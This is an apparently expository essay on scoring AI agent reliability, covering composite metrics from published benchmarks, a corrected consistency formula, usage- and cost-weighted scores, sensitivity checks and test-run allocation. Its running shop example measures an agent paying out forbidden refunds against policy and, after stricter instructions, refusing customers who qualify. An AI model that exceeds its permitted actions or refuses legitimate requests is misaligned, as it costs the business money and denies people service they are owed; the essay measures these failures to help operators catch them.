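Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of model releases. The overall score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. They had reached the same conclusion in an earlier version with 14 models. For the final version, they also blocked three ways agents could have found GAIA's answers, including online copies of the test. According to the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* of Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were still no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

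The individual measures differ widely. Across both benchmarks, agents scored 0.77 to 0.90 on the mix of actions but only 0.58 to 0.78 on their order, a pattern the researchers call "what but not when". Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Calibration improved in recent models, but discrimination ranged from 0.54 to 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. On τ-bench, most models' confidence did not help users identify which tasks had succeeded, so a shop could not use it to decide which refunds a person should check.

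Most agents coped well with tool faults and changed formats, but their scores varied more when the instructions were reworded, from 0.76 to 0.96. The good results on faults need some caution because few faults would reach the agent. Rabanser and colleagues injected a fault into 20% of tool calls, but in their published pseudocode, the software around the tool retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so the agent would see an error on only about 2% of calls. The shop's probe D is much harder because every run contains a timeout that the agent has to handle itself.

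A robustness ratio also does not show how accurate an agent is. An agent whose accuracy falls from 0.20 to 0.18 scores 0.90, the same as one whose accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.81. The least accurate agent on the leaderboard, which solves 17% of tasks, scores a perfect 1.00 for robustness to faults.

The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy partly depends on the scales. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, while the overall score ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. The two have a correlation of about 0.92, but the overall score can vary less because every agent scores at least 0.84 for robustness. A rise of ten points in accuracy and a rise of 0.03 in the overall score may therefore reflect the same improvement. The GAIA results are stronger evidence that reliability lags, because newer models became more accurate on GAIA while the overall score stayed about the same.

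The Brier score varies most between agents, from 0.43 to 0.84, so it influences the ranking most. It also depends heavily on accuracy if agents are overconfident. An agent that always reports 90% confidence scores 1 − (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.81) = 0.83 if it succeeds on 80% of tasks, but only 0.35 if it succeeds on 20%. If it succeeded on 20% and always reported 20% confidence, it would score 0.84.

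An agent can therefore have a high overall score despite low accuracy. In the GAIA benchmark results of Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an agent that answers 26% of questions correctly has the same overall score, 0.82, as one that answers 76% correctly. The less accurate agent is slightly more consistent, slightly less predictable, and equally robust.

### A correction to the consistency measure

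The outcome measure in the published study replaced one that did not work as intended. For a task with K runs and an observed pass rate p̂, the *Methodology* of Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard originally used

consistency = 1 − s² / (p̂(1 − p̂)), limited to the range 0 to 1

where s² is the sample variance, which divides the squared differences from the average by K − 1. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero when all runs agree.) Each run is either a 1 or a 0, so the sample variance is always K/(K − 1) times p̂(1 − p̂). With five runs, the ratio is 1.25 for every task with mixed results. Subtracting it from 1 gives −0.25, and the lower limit turns that into zero. The measure was really just the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed.

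Four readers independently reported the problem. The published formula is

consistency = 1 − p̂(1 − p̂) / 0.25 = (2p̂ − 1)²

For 4 passes in 5 runs, p̂ is 0.8. The old formula gives 0 and the new one gives 0.6² = 0.36.

| Passes in 5 runs | Earlier formula | Published formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard attributes the error to dividing by K − 1 instead of K. That explains the negative values, but dividing by K would still have given every mixed result a score of zero. The old denominator was the variance of a task with the same pass rate, which mixed results always match when divided by K, so the ratio would always be 1. Fixing the measure required changing the denominator to 0.25, the largest variance any pass/fail task can have, which occurs at a pass rate of one half.

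Consistency is informative only alongside the pass rate, because the table is symmetrical and an agent that always fails scores 1, just as one that always passes does. On the shop's probe D, an agent that recovers from 70% of timeouts and one that recovers from 30% both score 0.16. On GAIA, the least accurate agent gets 13% of answers correct but has an outcome consistency of 0.84, and no other agent scores higher.

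With few runs, the published formula also gives values that are too high on average, for the same reason that a power of the observed pass rate overstates pass^k. If the true pass rate is p and the runs are independent, the bias is 4p(1 − p)/K:

average of (2p̂ − 1)² = (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

An agent that passes half the time has a true consistency of 0, but with five runs it scores 0.20 on average. At a pass rate of 0.8, the true consistency is 0.36, and the average score is 0.49 with five runs and 0.39 with 20. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately chose the formula to describe the runs they observed instead of estimating what more runs would show. That is reasonable as long as every agent has the same number of runs. With five runs, the measured value is on average 0.2 plus 0.8 times the true one, so the order of the agents stays the same but the gaps between them shrink. The leaderboard's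 range of 0.55 to 0.87 for outcome consistency would correspond to true values of about 0.44 to 0.84. Comparing an agent tested five times with one tested 20 times would favour the one with fewer runs.

### ClawArena's score for streaks

The order of successes and failures plays no part in the rules so far. Ji, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *ClawArena*, built a composite that depends on it. Their benchmark has 12 scenarios with 337 rounds in total. In each scenario, the agent answers questions and carries out checks while new messages and files arrive, some of which contradict earlier ones. For N rounds, with S successes in k unbroken streaks and F failures in m unbroken streaks, the formulas are

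completion = S / N

success cohesion = (S − k) / (N − 1)

failure dispersion = 1 − (F − m) / (N − 1)

composite = (completion + cohesion × dispersion) / 2

S − k is the number of neighbouring pairs of rounds that both succeed, and F − m is the number that both fail. An agent that succeeds in three of five rounds has a completion rate of 0.6 in any order, but the order can change its composite. If successes and failures alternate, cohesion is 0, dispersion is 1 and the composite is (0.6 + 0)/2 = 0.30. If the three successes come before the two failures, cohesion is 0.5, dispersion is 0.75 and the composite is 0.488.

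Multiplying cohesion by dispersion prevents a high value on one from fully making up for a low value on the other. Averaging the product with completion then allows a high completion score to make up for low values on both.

Ji and colleagues intended the formula to penalise clustered failures, but it often rewards them. For example, over 28 rounds, an agent that succeeds 21 times and then fails seven times in a row has a cohesion of 20/27 and a dispersion of 21/27, for a composite of 0.66. An agent with the same number of successes but seven isolated failures has a cohesion of 13/27 and a dispersion of 1, for a composite of 0.62. The first agent has stopped working and an operator would want an alarm, yet it gets the higher score because grouping the failures also groups the successes, which raises cohesion more than it lowers dispersion.

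The streak terms may also add little information. If rounds were independent with pass rate p, cohesion would be about p² and dispersion about 1 − (1 − p)². GPT-5.5, which had the highest composite at 68.3 out of 100, completed 78.3% of rounds. If its rounds were independent, its cohesion would be 0.614 and its dispersion 0.953, close to the published values of 0.612 and 0.951. Its composite therefore depends almost entirely on its completion rate.

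The figures for GPT-5.1 do not fit the definitions. Cohesion plus dispersion minus 1 should be close to the share of successes minus the share of failures. GPT-5.1's published values therefore imply that it passed about 76% of rounds, but its reported completion rate is 70.3%. This discrepancy may be why it ranks above GPT-5.4, which completed 71.2%.

GPT-5.5's composite was 68.3 with one harness and 44.5 with another, a difference almost as large as the 29 points between the best and worst of 15 models on the same harness. A streak score also suits the shop less well than ClawArena, where the order of rounds matters because they build on one another. The shop's probes each start afresh, so rearranging the daily schedule could change the streak score even if the agent stayed the same.

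### The Agent Stability Index

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes a composite for a different purpose, detecting drift in systems where several agents work together. The Agent Stability Index has 12 measures in four groups, each scaled so that 1 means perfectly stable:

| Group | Measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | Similarity of outputs, stability of reasoning, calibration of confidence | 0.30 |
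| Tool use | Choice of tools, their order, the parameters passed to them | 0.25 |
| Coordination between agents | Agreement, efficiency of handoffs, keeping to assigned roles | 0.25 |
| Behavioural boundaries | Length of outputs, new kinds of error, rate of human intervention | 0.20 |

The index is the weighted arithmetic mean of the group averages. The first 20 interactions serve as a baseline, and the operator recalculates the index over windows of 50 interactions. An index below 0.75 for three windows in a row counts as drift.

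Because the index averages its groups of measures, it can miss a severe problem. Rath calls human intervention "the ultimate drift indicator", yet its weight is only a third of 0.20, or 0.067. If that measure fell from 1 to 0 while everything else stayed perfect, the index would be 0.93, and the alarm triggers only below 0.75. If the whole behavioural boundaries group fell to zero, the index would still be 0.80. If only tool use or only coordination fell to zero, the index would be exactly 0.75, which is not low enough to trigger the alarm. Response consistency is the only group that could trigger it on its own.

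The evidence for the index comes entirely from simulation. Rath simulated 847 workflows in business automation, financial analysis and compliance, using assumed behaviour for models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and set the correct answers through the simulation's own parameters. Drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions, and the success rate was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifting ones. Because these numbers follow from the simulation's assumptions, they don't show how quickly real agents drift or whether the index would detect it. The shop has only one agent, so it would also have to drop or replace the coordination group.

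### The case for keeping results apart

In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) reject a composite score. Their working draft proposes a standard document for each agent that a bank or other financial firm deploys. The document specifies how independently the agent works, in what setting, which actions it may and may not take, and what controls contain it. It then reports the test results separately, including success over repeated runs, consistency, robustness, compliance with rules, and attempts at prohibited actions.

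Each profile also has floors, minimum results that the firm sets before testing. An agent that misses a safety floor gets no profile, however high its average. Hsu and colleagues argue that an average can hide a critical failure, as happens when V's good results on three probes outweigh its 40% failure rate on forbidden refunds. Under a profile with a floor of 0.80 on probe C, V would fail because it scored 0.60 on that probe, and the operator would see all four scores (0.99, 0.99, 0.60 and 0.99).

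Separate results are also easier to act on. If the shop's composite falls by two points, the operator still has to find out which probe caused it. A profile shows this directly, and nobody has to decide how many failed order look-ups are as bad as one forbidden refund.

The proposal does use one summary figure, for the quality of the evidence. Assurance is level 1 if it rests on the firm's own documents, level 2 if the firm has tested the agent, and level 3 if an independent assessor has tested it. A profile can have different levels for autonomy, setting, actions and controls. Its headline level is the lowest of the four, so strong evidence in three areas can't make up for weak evidence in the fourth.

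The main argument for a composite is that many decisions need a ranking. Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall score to compare agents, although they advise users to look at the separate measures too. Floors are enough for a yes-or-no decision about release, and a profile is enough when one agent is at least as good as another on every probe. For example, if V's pass rate on C rose to 0.90, V would beat W on every probe and the shop could choose without a composite.

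Most comparisons are less clear. Suppose two agents meet every floor, but one is better at order look-ups and the other at refunds. A profile leaves the reader to weigh look-ups against refunds, so two managers could choose different agents from the same profile without stating why. A composite makes the trade-off explicit, so that others can check it and apply it in the same way next time. The shop can combine the two approaches by setting a floor for probe C and ranking the agents that meet it by composite score.

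## What changes when some probes count for more?

An operator who averages the four probes equally treats a missed timeout as seriously as a forbidden refund. To change that, the operator gives each probe a weight, with the weights adding up to 1:

score = w_A × p_A + w_B × p_B + w_C × p_C + w_D × p_D

A weighted score can fall anywhere between the lowest and highest pass rates, so the shop's agent could score from 0.70 to 0.98 depending on the weights. The score therefore means little until the operator says where the weights came from.

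### Weights from use

The oldest approach in software testing weights each task by how often it comes up. Musa (1993), *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, uses the usage profile, which it calls an operational profile, to decide where testing effort should go. A later article by the same engineer, StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, gives the example of a call-forwarding service with 500 test cases. Fax calls made up 17% of the service's use, so they got 85 of the cases. According to the article, usage figures usually exist already, often in the business side's records or in logs from an earlier version, and a profile with some errors is far better than none.

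The same shares can serve as weights. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes the chance of failure as a sum over all possible requests, each counted by its share of use. For the shop, the sum is

0.70 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.08 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.044

so the usage-weighted score is 0.956. This is an estimate of the chance that a randomly chosen request succeeds. None of the other weighting schemes gives that. Even here, the estimate is only as good as the match between each probe and the tasks it stands for.

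Zhao illustrates the case for weighting by use with Adams's old study of nine IBM software products. About a third of the faults found would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 of these faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

If reliability depends on use, two shops can get different reliability from the same agent, and the size of the difference depends on how much the agent's pass rate varies between tasks. When some share of the traffic moves from one kind of task to another, the score changes by that share times the difference between the two pass rates. Suppose the agent passes 98% of order look-ups and 70% of timeouts, and a failing supplier raises timeouts from 2% to 12% of the shop's requests while look-ups fall by the same amount. The score drops by 0.10 × (0.98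 − 0.70) = 0.028, although the agent has not changed. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) shows the effect with two sets of reading questions. Moving the weight on one set from 0.10 to 0.90 changed the estimated reliability of OpenAI's GPT-4o considerably and that of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 only a little. An operator who updates the usage profile should therefore recalculate the old scores with the new weights before comparing them.

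The profile is itself an estimate. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, put limits on each share. If m of the M requests in a log are of a given kind, they place its share between

m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s)

where s is the strength of the operator's prior belief, counted in imaginary requests. With 8 forbidden refunds among 100 logged requests and s = 2, the limits are 0.078 and 0.098. They cover only the doubt about the prior. The ordinary sampling error of a share of 8% in 100 requests is larger, at 0.027, so a shop with a short log should worry more about that.

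Errors in the profile may still matter less than errors in the pass rates. Tunctürk and colleagues had three language models read pages about chemicals and vote on which hazard statements each page listed. They assumed that 20% of requests would concern substances with a single statement. Letting that share vary from 5% to 35% increased the width of the range for the system's failure probability from 0.026 to 0.038, so most of the width came from uncertainty about the models. That uncertainty was large partly because the test used only nine substances.

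### Weights from use and cost

The usage-weighted score treats all failures as equally bad, but for the shop, failing to look up an order costs 1 unit and paying a forbidden refund costs 100. Multiplying each share of use by the cost of a failure gives 0.7 for A, 2 for B, 8 for C and 0.1 for D, a total of 10.8. Dividing each product by the total gives weights of 0.065, 0.185, 0.741 and 0.009. With these weights, the score is 0.940.

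The shop loses an average of 0.644 units per request to the agent's failures, compared with 10.8 if the agent failed at everything. The ratio is 0.060, so a score of 0.940 means that the agent avoids 94% of the loss it could cause. The score is no longer the probability of an event. Pan and colleagues similarly measure the risk from rule violations as the chance of a violation times its average severity.

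The average loss per request is often more useful to report than the score, because the score can rise even when losses grow. If forbidden refunds came to cost 200 units each instead of 100, the average loss would rise from 0.644 to 1.044 units per request, but the score would also rise, from 0.940 to 0.944. The score would rise because the extra cost shifts weight onto probe C, whose pass rate of 0.95 is above the old score.

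A table by Musa, reproduced in RIT's university course *SE 350 Software Process & Product Quality*, applies the same logic to reliability targets. It allows one failure an hour if each costs $1, one in 10 hours at $10, one in 100 hours at $100, and so on up to one in a million hours at about $1 million. The expected loss in every row is $1 an hour. The shop's agent has far less even losses per request, at 0.014 units on look-ups, 0.2 on ordinary refunds, 0.4 on forbidden refunds and 0.03 on timeouts, so the forbidden refunds deserve attention first.

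The scheme's weak point is the cost column. Pan and colleagues note that most agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic. An average cost of 100 units could come from refunds that all cost about 100, or from many cheap ones and an occasional loss of 10,000, and a shop with a short history can't tell which. A gate on probe C protects better against the occasional disaster than a larger weight does.

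### Weights from judgement and from past outcomes

When nobody has usage or cost figures, experts can set the weights. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) describes one common method, in which each expert divides 100 tokens among the measures. The resulting score expresses the experts' priorities and has no unit. Paruolo and colleagues point out that the ratio of two weights is an exchange rate. With the shop's usage-times-cost weights, a four-point rise on B or an 80-point rise on D offsets a one-point fall on C. Experts can probably judge a trade like that more easily than they can choose a percentage weight for C.

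Equal weights are also a judgement, and they make each kind of task count in proportion to the number of probes that cover it. *Nation-based peer assessment of Europe’s Sustainable Development Goal performance* calls this the embedded weight. In its index, the environment has a weight of 34% because 57 of the 166 equally weighted indicators concern it. If the shop added a second timeout probe with the same pass rate of 0.70, the weight on timeouts would rise from 25% to 40%, and the equal-weight score would drop from 0.883 to 0.846.

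Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a more systematic form of judgement. Engineers list every way a system could fail, with its causes and effects. Traditionally, they then rate how severe each failure is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, usually from 1 to 10, and multiply the three ratings to get a priority. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, adapted the method to agents because, they argue, averages mostly reflect the frequent, easy cases. They assess severity, probability and breadth of impact, and sort failures into four levels, from catastrophic to negligible. In a test on 220 runs of a simulated auditing system, they used fixed rules to send 243 critical findings to people and 10,210 marginal ones to automatic tracking.

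Boston and colleagues use their levels to decide who looks at a failure. Turning such ratings into weights for a composite score is riskier. A severity of 10 need not be twice as bad as a 5, so multiplying the ratings gives a number with no clear meaning. Including the occurrence rating also counts the failure rate twice, since the pass rate already reflects it. If the agent became better at refusing forbidden refunds, the occurrence rating would fall and lower probe C's weight. The detection rating does add information, because a customer whose order look-up fails will complain, but one who receives an undeserved refund probably won't. The shop could include that difference in the cost of a failure.

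The remaining approach is to derive the weights from past outcomes. *Disentangling the value equation*, a paper on health care, combines several patient outcomes into one figure, with weights found by regressing patients' quality of life on those outcomes. The shop could similarly regress its weekly losses on the weekly pass rates of its probes. The score would then predict losses as long as conditions stay like those in the data. However, a regression can estimate a probe's weight only if the probe's pass rate varies. If the agent's handling of forbidden refunds had never changed during the recorded weeks, the regression could not produce a weight for probe C, however expensive its failures are. With a short record, chance also affects the fitted weights.

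Some statistical methods set weights without using any outcome. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the weights that make the score vary most. Applied to the shop's daily results, it would weight probe D heavily, because a pass rate of 0.70 produces the most random variation from day to day, and the operator's score would be largely noise.

### One fall, three scores

Suppose a new version of the model makes the agent more generous, and its pass rate on probe C falls from 0.95 to 0.85. The shop now pays out three times as many forbidden refunds. With 20 runs of each probe a day, the standard error of a weighted score is

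√(Σ w²p(1 − p) / 20)

where the sum runs over the four probes.

| | Equal weights | Usage | Usage × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on A, B, C, D | 0.25 each | 0.70, 0.20, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.065, 0.185, 0.741, 0.009 |
| Score before the fall | 0.883 | 0.956 | 0.940 |
| Fall in the score | 0.025 | 0.008 | 0.074 |
| Standard error, one day's runs | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.038 |
| Fall divided by standard error | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.9 |

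Only the score weighted by usage times cost has much chance of showing the fall in a single day. Suppose the operator sets an alarm at a level that a stable agent's score would cross one day in twenty. On the first day after the change, the usage-times-cost score would trigger the alarm about half the time, the equal-weight score about one time in five, and the usage-weighted score less than one time in ten.

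The usage score correctly shows that the chance of a random request succeeding has fallen by only 0.8 points, because few customers ask for forbidden refunds. But the shop's losses have more than doubled, from 0.644 to 1.444 units per request. Operators need the usage weights to see how often customers get what they asked for, and weights that account for losses to see what the agent's mistakes cost, so it is reasonable to publish both scores.

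### Stated weight and actual influence

A probe with a large weight can still have little effect on the differences between scores. If every agent always passes a probe, it adds the same amount to every agent's score every day, so it explains none of those differences, even with a weight of 0.90.

Paruolo and colleagues measure a component's influence by asking how much less the score would vary, on average, if that component were held fixed. For a score y and a component x_i, the measure is

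S_i = Var(E[y | x_i]) / Var(y)

The numerator is the variance of the average score at each value of x_i. If the components are independent, the formula reduces to

S_i = w_i²σ_i² / Σ w_j²σ_j²

where σ_i² is the variance of component i. The weight enters squared, and so does the component's standard deviation.

The paper's main example is a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. If publications have seven times the variance of the other two and all three are independent, publications account for 78% of the variation in the overall score and the others for 11% each. (The paper gives 1.6% for the others, which is inconsistent with its own formula.) Putting all three on the same scale does not fully solve the problem. If their variances are equal but teaching and administrative work have a correlation of 0.7, S is 0.66 for each of those two and only 0.23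 for publications. A researcher could fairly complain that publications count for less than their equal weight implies.

Applied to the shop's daily scores, the same formula gives these shares of the variance for an agent whose true pass rates stay constant:

| Probe | Equal weights: weight | Share of variance | Usage: weight | Share of variance | Usage × cost: weight | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
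| A | 25% | 5% | 70% | 71% | 6% | under 1% |
| B | 25% | 25% | 20% | 26% | 19% | 11% |
| C | 25% | 13% | 8% | 2% | 74% | 89% |
| D | 25% | 57% | 2% | 1% | 1% | under 1% |

With equal weights, more than half of the score's daily movement comes from probe D, which tests recovery from timeouts, so a chart of the score would mostly show chance variation in 20 timeout runs. With usage-times-cost weights, the chart would nearly match one of probe C's pass rate, and the operator may as well plot that rate directly.

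The variance in this table is noise because the agent is assumed to be stable. When comparing agents, the relevant variance is between their true pass rates, and each probe's influence on it can be quite different. If every candidate agent recovers from about 70% of timeouts, probe D will add a lot of noise to the comparison but contribute almost nothing to the real differences between agents. A probe's influence depends on the set of scores being analyzed, so a figure for it is meaningless unless the operator specifies that set.

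In published rankings, a component's weight often differs greatly from its influence. Paruolo and colleagues found that the ratio of teachers to students had 20% of the weight in the 2008 *Times Higher Education Supplement* university ranking but only about 9% of the total influence. In an index of sustainable societies, two components had the same weight, but holding one fixed would have removed about two thirds of the variance, compared with about a tenth for the other.

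Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, take this further by splitting each component's influence into two parts. They predict the component from all the others by regression, then keep the residual, which is the part the others can't predict. The residual's influence on the score is the component's own contribution, and the rest of the component's influence comes from correlation. If nearly all of the influence comes from correlation, changing the component's weight will have little effect.

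They also had a computer search for weights that would give each component its intended influence. This worked for an index of how much water a landscape retains, whose five components are only weakly correlated. With equal weights of 0.20, each component had between 10% and 31% of the total influence, and weights between 0.10 and 0.29 made their influence equal. The search failed for an index of how well countries govern their oil, gas and mining, where one component, reporting practices, was supposed to count twice as much as each of the other three. It reached that goal only with weights of 0.12, 1.30, −0.46 and 0.05. The negative weight was on safeguards, so better safeguards would have lowered a country's score. When the researchers ruled out negative weights, nearly all the weight went to reporting practices, and South Africa dropped 31 places out of 58 while Algeria rose 18.

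Becker and colleagues recommend the search for learning about an index but advise against applying its results blindly. The shop has a further reason for caution. The search makes sense only if a stated weight is a target for influence, which is plausible when experts set weights by dividing up tokens. Usage and cost weights describe customers and money, so they stay correct whether or not a probe's results vary. If the agent never failed probe C, the probe would have no influence on the score, but that would be a good result and would need no correction.

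### When the choice of weights matters

Several classic results suggest that people worry too much about weights. Samuel Wilks showed in 1938 that when many positively correlated measures are summed, almost any two sets of positive weights give nearly the same ranking. Howard Wainer argued in 1976 that replacing regression weights with equal ones usually makes predictions only slightly less accurate. In 1979, Robyn Dawes gathered cases in which equally weighted sums predicted outcomes better than expert judges did.

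The reason is easy to see in a simple case. Take d measures with the same variance, where every pair has the same correlation ρ. The correlation between the equal-weight score and a score with weights w is

√[(ρ + (1 − ρ)/d) / (ρ + (1 − ρ)Σw²)]

The shop's usage-times-cost weights are very uneven, with Σw² = 0.587. If agents' pass rates on the four probes were uncorrelated, the correlation between the weighted and equally weighted scores would be 0.65. It would rise to 0.89 if the correlation between each pair of probes (ρ) were 0.5, and to 0.98 if ρ were 0.9. Adding more probes raises it further, provided that a few probes don't carry most of the weight.

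Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic" in cases like the United Nations' Human Development Index for 2009. Its four components had correlations of 0.70 to 0.81 with one another. Their weights ranged from 11% to 33%, but holding any one component fixed would have reduced the variance of the index by a similar amount, between 77% and 84%.

Something similar probably holds for broad comparisons of AI agents. A much stronger model tends to be better at most tasks, so a ranking that spans weak and strong models should look much the same under many sets of weights. But operators usually compare a few good agents, or two versions of the same one, and in those comparisons an improvement on one probe often comes at the expense of another.

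Suppose the shop tells its agent to be stricter about refunds. The agent's pass rate on C rises from 0.95 to 0.99, but its pass rate on B falls from 0.90 to 0.84 because it now turns down some customers who qualify. The equal-weight score drops by 0.005 and the usage score by 0.009, but the usage-times-cost score rises by 0.019, so whether the new instructions are an improvement depends on the weights.

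Agents V and W, from the comparison of combination rules, are a starker case. V, which is weak only on probe C, beats W with equal weights and also with usage weights, by 0.959 to 0.880. With usage-times-cost weights, V scores only 0.701. W overtakes V once probe C's weight exceeds 0.282.

The classic results also concern rankings and predictions, not the level of a score. The shop's agent scores 0.883 or 0.956 depending on the weights, so the choice of weights determines whether it meets a release threshold of 0.90. A threshold is therefore meaningful only with the weights it was set for.

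### Sharing out the runs

Running each probe 20 times a day is wasteful if the probes have very different weights. When probes are weighted by usage times cost, probe D has less than 1% of the weight but gets a quarter of the runs.

To find the best division, suppose the operator can afford N runs a day and gives n_i of them to probe i. The variance of the score is Σ w_i²p_i(1 − p_i)/n_i. One more run of probe i reduces its term by about w_i²p_i(1 − p_i)/n_i². If that reduction were larger for one probe than for another, moving a run to it would make the score more precise, so at the optimum the reductions must be equal. This gives

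n_i proportional to w_i × √(p_i(1 − p_i))

and a standard error of Σ w_i√(p_i(1 − p_i)) / √N. Survey statisticians know the rule as Neyman allocation. It favours probes that have a large weight or a pass rate near one half.

| Probe | Equal runs | Best for the score | At least 10 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 3 | 10 |
| B | 20 | 19 | 15 |
| C | 20 | 56 | 45 |
| D | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Standard error of usage × cost score | 0.038 | 0.026 | 0.028 |

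The best division of the 80 daily runs among the probes cuts the standard error by a third. Giving each probe the same number of runs would take about 176 runs a day to reach the same precision.

The drawback is that probes A and D now run very rarely. With two runs a day, the operator needs ten days to collect as many results on timeouts as the old schedule gave in one. If a software update completely broke the agent's recovery from timeouts, both runs on the first day would fail, but that already happens about one day in eleven (0.3² = 0.09). The formula minimises the error of the total at today's pass rates and doesn't account for the need to notice a change in any single probe.

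Giving every probe a minimum number of runs solves most of this problem. With at least 10 runs per probe and the rest divided between B and C by the same rule, every probe gets a usable number of runs, and the standard error is 0.028, only slightly worse than the optimum.

The rule also needs the pass rates, which the operator knows only approximately. If the agent passes a probe 20 times out of 20 in one day, the observed p(1 − p) is zero, and the formula would never run that probe again. Using the mean of the Beta posterior, which is 0.95 after 20 straight passes, avoids this. Calculating the division of runs from several weeks of results and updating it only occasionally also prevents one lucky day from changing the schedule much.

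Musa's rule is simpler: it divides tests in proportion to use. For the shop, this means 56 runs on A, 16 on B, 6 on C and 2 on D. The unweighted share of runs that pass is then almost exactly the usage-weighted score, with a standard error of 0.022. The same schedule would be a poor choice for the usage-times-cost score because the standard error would be 0.067. StickyMinds' article allows for this by adjusting the test frequencies for critical operations.

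When probes aren't run in proportion to real use, the weights have to correct for the difference. Zhao describes testing the tasks most likely to fail more often than customers request them, then reweighting the results by actual use to get an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. If an operator ran probe C 56 times a day and reported the raw share of successful runs, that share would depend on the test schedule as much as on the agent's reliability.

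### Testing the weights

Most weights are partly guesswork, so an operator should check how much the result depends on them. The usual method is to draw many sets of weights at random, recalculate the scores with each set, and report each agent's range of scores and how often it comes first.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, tested how much a trust score changes when its weights change. The score rates skills, which are third-party packages that extend what an agent can do. It combines ratings of a skill's publisher, code analysis results, popularity and security record, with weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. Bhardwaj recalculated the scores of ten constructed skills with 100 random sets of weights. The standard deviation of a skill's score averaged 13% of its mean and ranged from 7% to 17%. Bhardwaj also reports that skills with mixed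 signals varied by 25% or more, which contradicts the reported maximum of 17%.

A variation of 13% is large enough to affect decisions. The trust score places skills in four levels, with boundaries at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. A skill that averages 0.70 would have a standard deviation of 0.09, so many of the random weightings would lift it into the top level. The published figures don't show whether any two skills changed order, which someone choosing between them would want to know.

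The effect of random weights on the shop's choice between V and W can be calculated exactly. If every set of four positive weights that add up to 1 is equally likely, V scores between 0.74 and 0.98 in the middle 90% of draws. W always scores 0.88 because all its pass rates are equal. V scores higher than W in 63% of draws.

That looks like an open contest mainly because the draws ignore everything the shop knows, so they include weightings in which recovering from timeouts makes up most of the score. Varying the weights only within a range that somebody would defend is more informative. *The Use of Information Entropy and Expert Opinion* does this for judgement by asking experts for a minimum and a maximum weight instead of a single value. The shop can do the same with its costs. If a forbidden refund costs between 50 and 200 units, V scores between 0.66 and 0.76, well below W throughout.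 The present agent's score varies only from 0.935 to 0.944.

The operator can also calculate when the decision would change. With the other costs and the usage profile fixed, V overtakes W only if a forbidden refund costs less than about 14 units. An ordinary refund that goes wrong already costs 10. The shop can therefore prefer W without knowing whether a forbidden refund costs 80 or 150. A manager who prefers V would have to argue that paying out money against policy is hardly worse than delaying a legitimate refund.

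## How precise is the combined score?

The standard errors in the previous section cover only chance variation between runs of the same probe. A score can also be wrong because the operator chose unusually easy probes, tested on a bad day, marked some runs incorrectly or used a slow server. Running each probe twenty more times on the same afternoon would not reduce any of these errors.

### Where the variation comes from

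| Source of variation | Example at the shop | What reduces its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | One agent is better than another at most tasks | Nothing should, because the score is meant to measure this |
| Probe | Some tasks are hard for every agent | Giving all agents the same probes |
| Agent and probe together | One agent is unusually good at refunds | More probes |
| Run | The agent passes a probe and fails it five minutes later | More runs |
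| Day | The order tool is slow all Tuesday | Testing on more days |
| Grader | The model that marks refusals accepts vague reasons | A clearer marking rule, or several graders |
| Test environment | The test server has too little memory | Fixed, documented resources |

A variance component is the amount of variance that comes from one source. If the sources are independent, their components add up to the total variance. Wiedmann and colleagues split the variance in scores this way on four tasks. Among genuine attempts, differences between configurations explained 46.1% of the variance, and the other 53.9% came from repeating the same configuration. A ranking based on a single run of each configuration would therefore reflect chance as much as quality.

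Separating the components takes repeated runs. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* explains that with one run per probe, you can't tell whether an agent is weak on that probe or was unlucky. This matters because mixed results are common. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, about a third of task-agent pairs had both successes and failures, according to *Evaluating More with Less* (2026).

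### This suite, or all tasks like it

Suppose an agent attempts 50 probes once each. It passes each of 25 probes with probability 0.95 and each of the other 25 with probability 0.15, so its true average pass rate is 0.55.

If the operator only wants to know how the agent does on these 50 probes, the runs are the only source of error. The variance of one run is p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 for the easy probes and 0.1275 for the hard ones, or 0.0875 on average. The standard error of the score is

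√(0.0875 / 50) = 0.042

Now suppose the operator drew the 50 probes at random from a large pool of tasks and wants to know how the agent would do on the whole pool. Another draw might have contained 29 easy probes and 21 hard ones. The pass rates lie 0.40 either side of their average, so the variance between probes is 0.40² = 0.16. With r runs per probe, the standard error is

√((0.16 + 0.0875/r) / 50)

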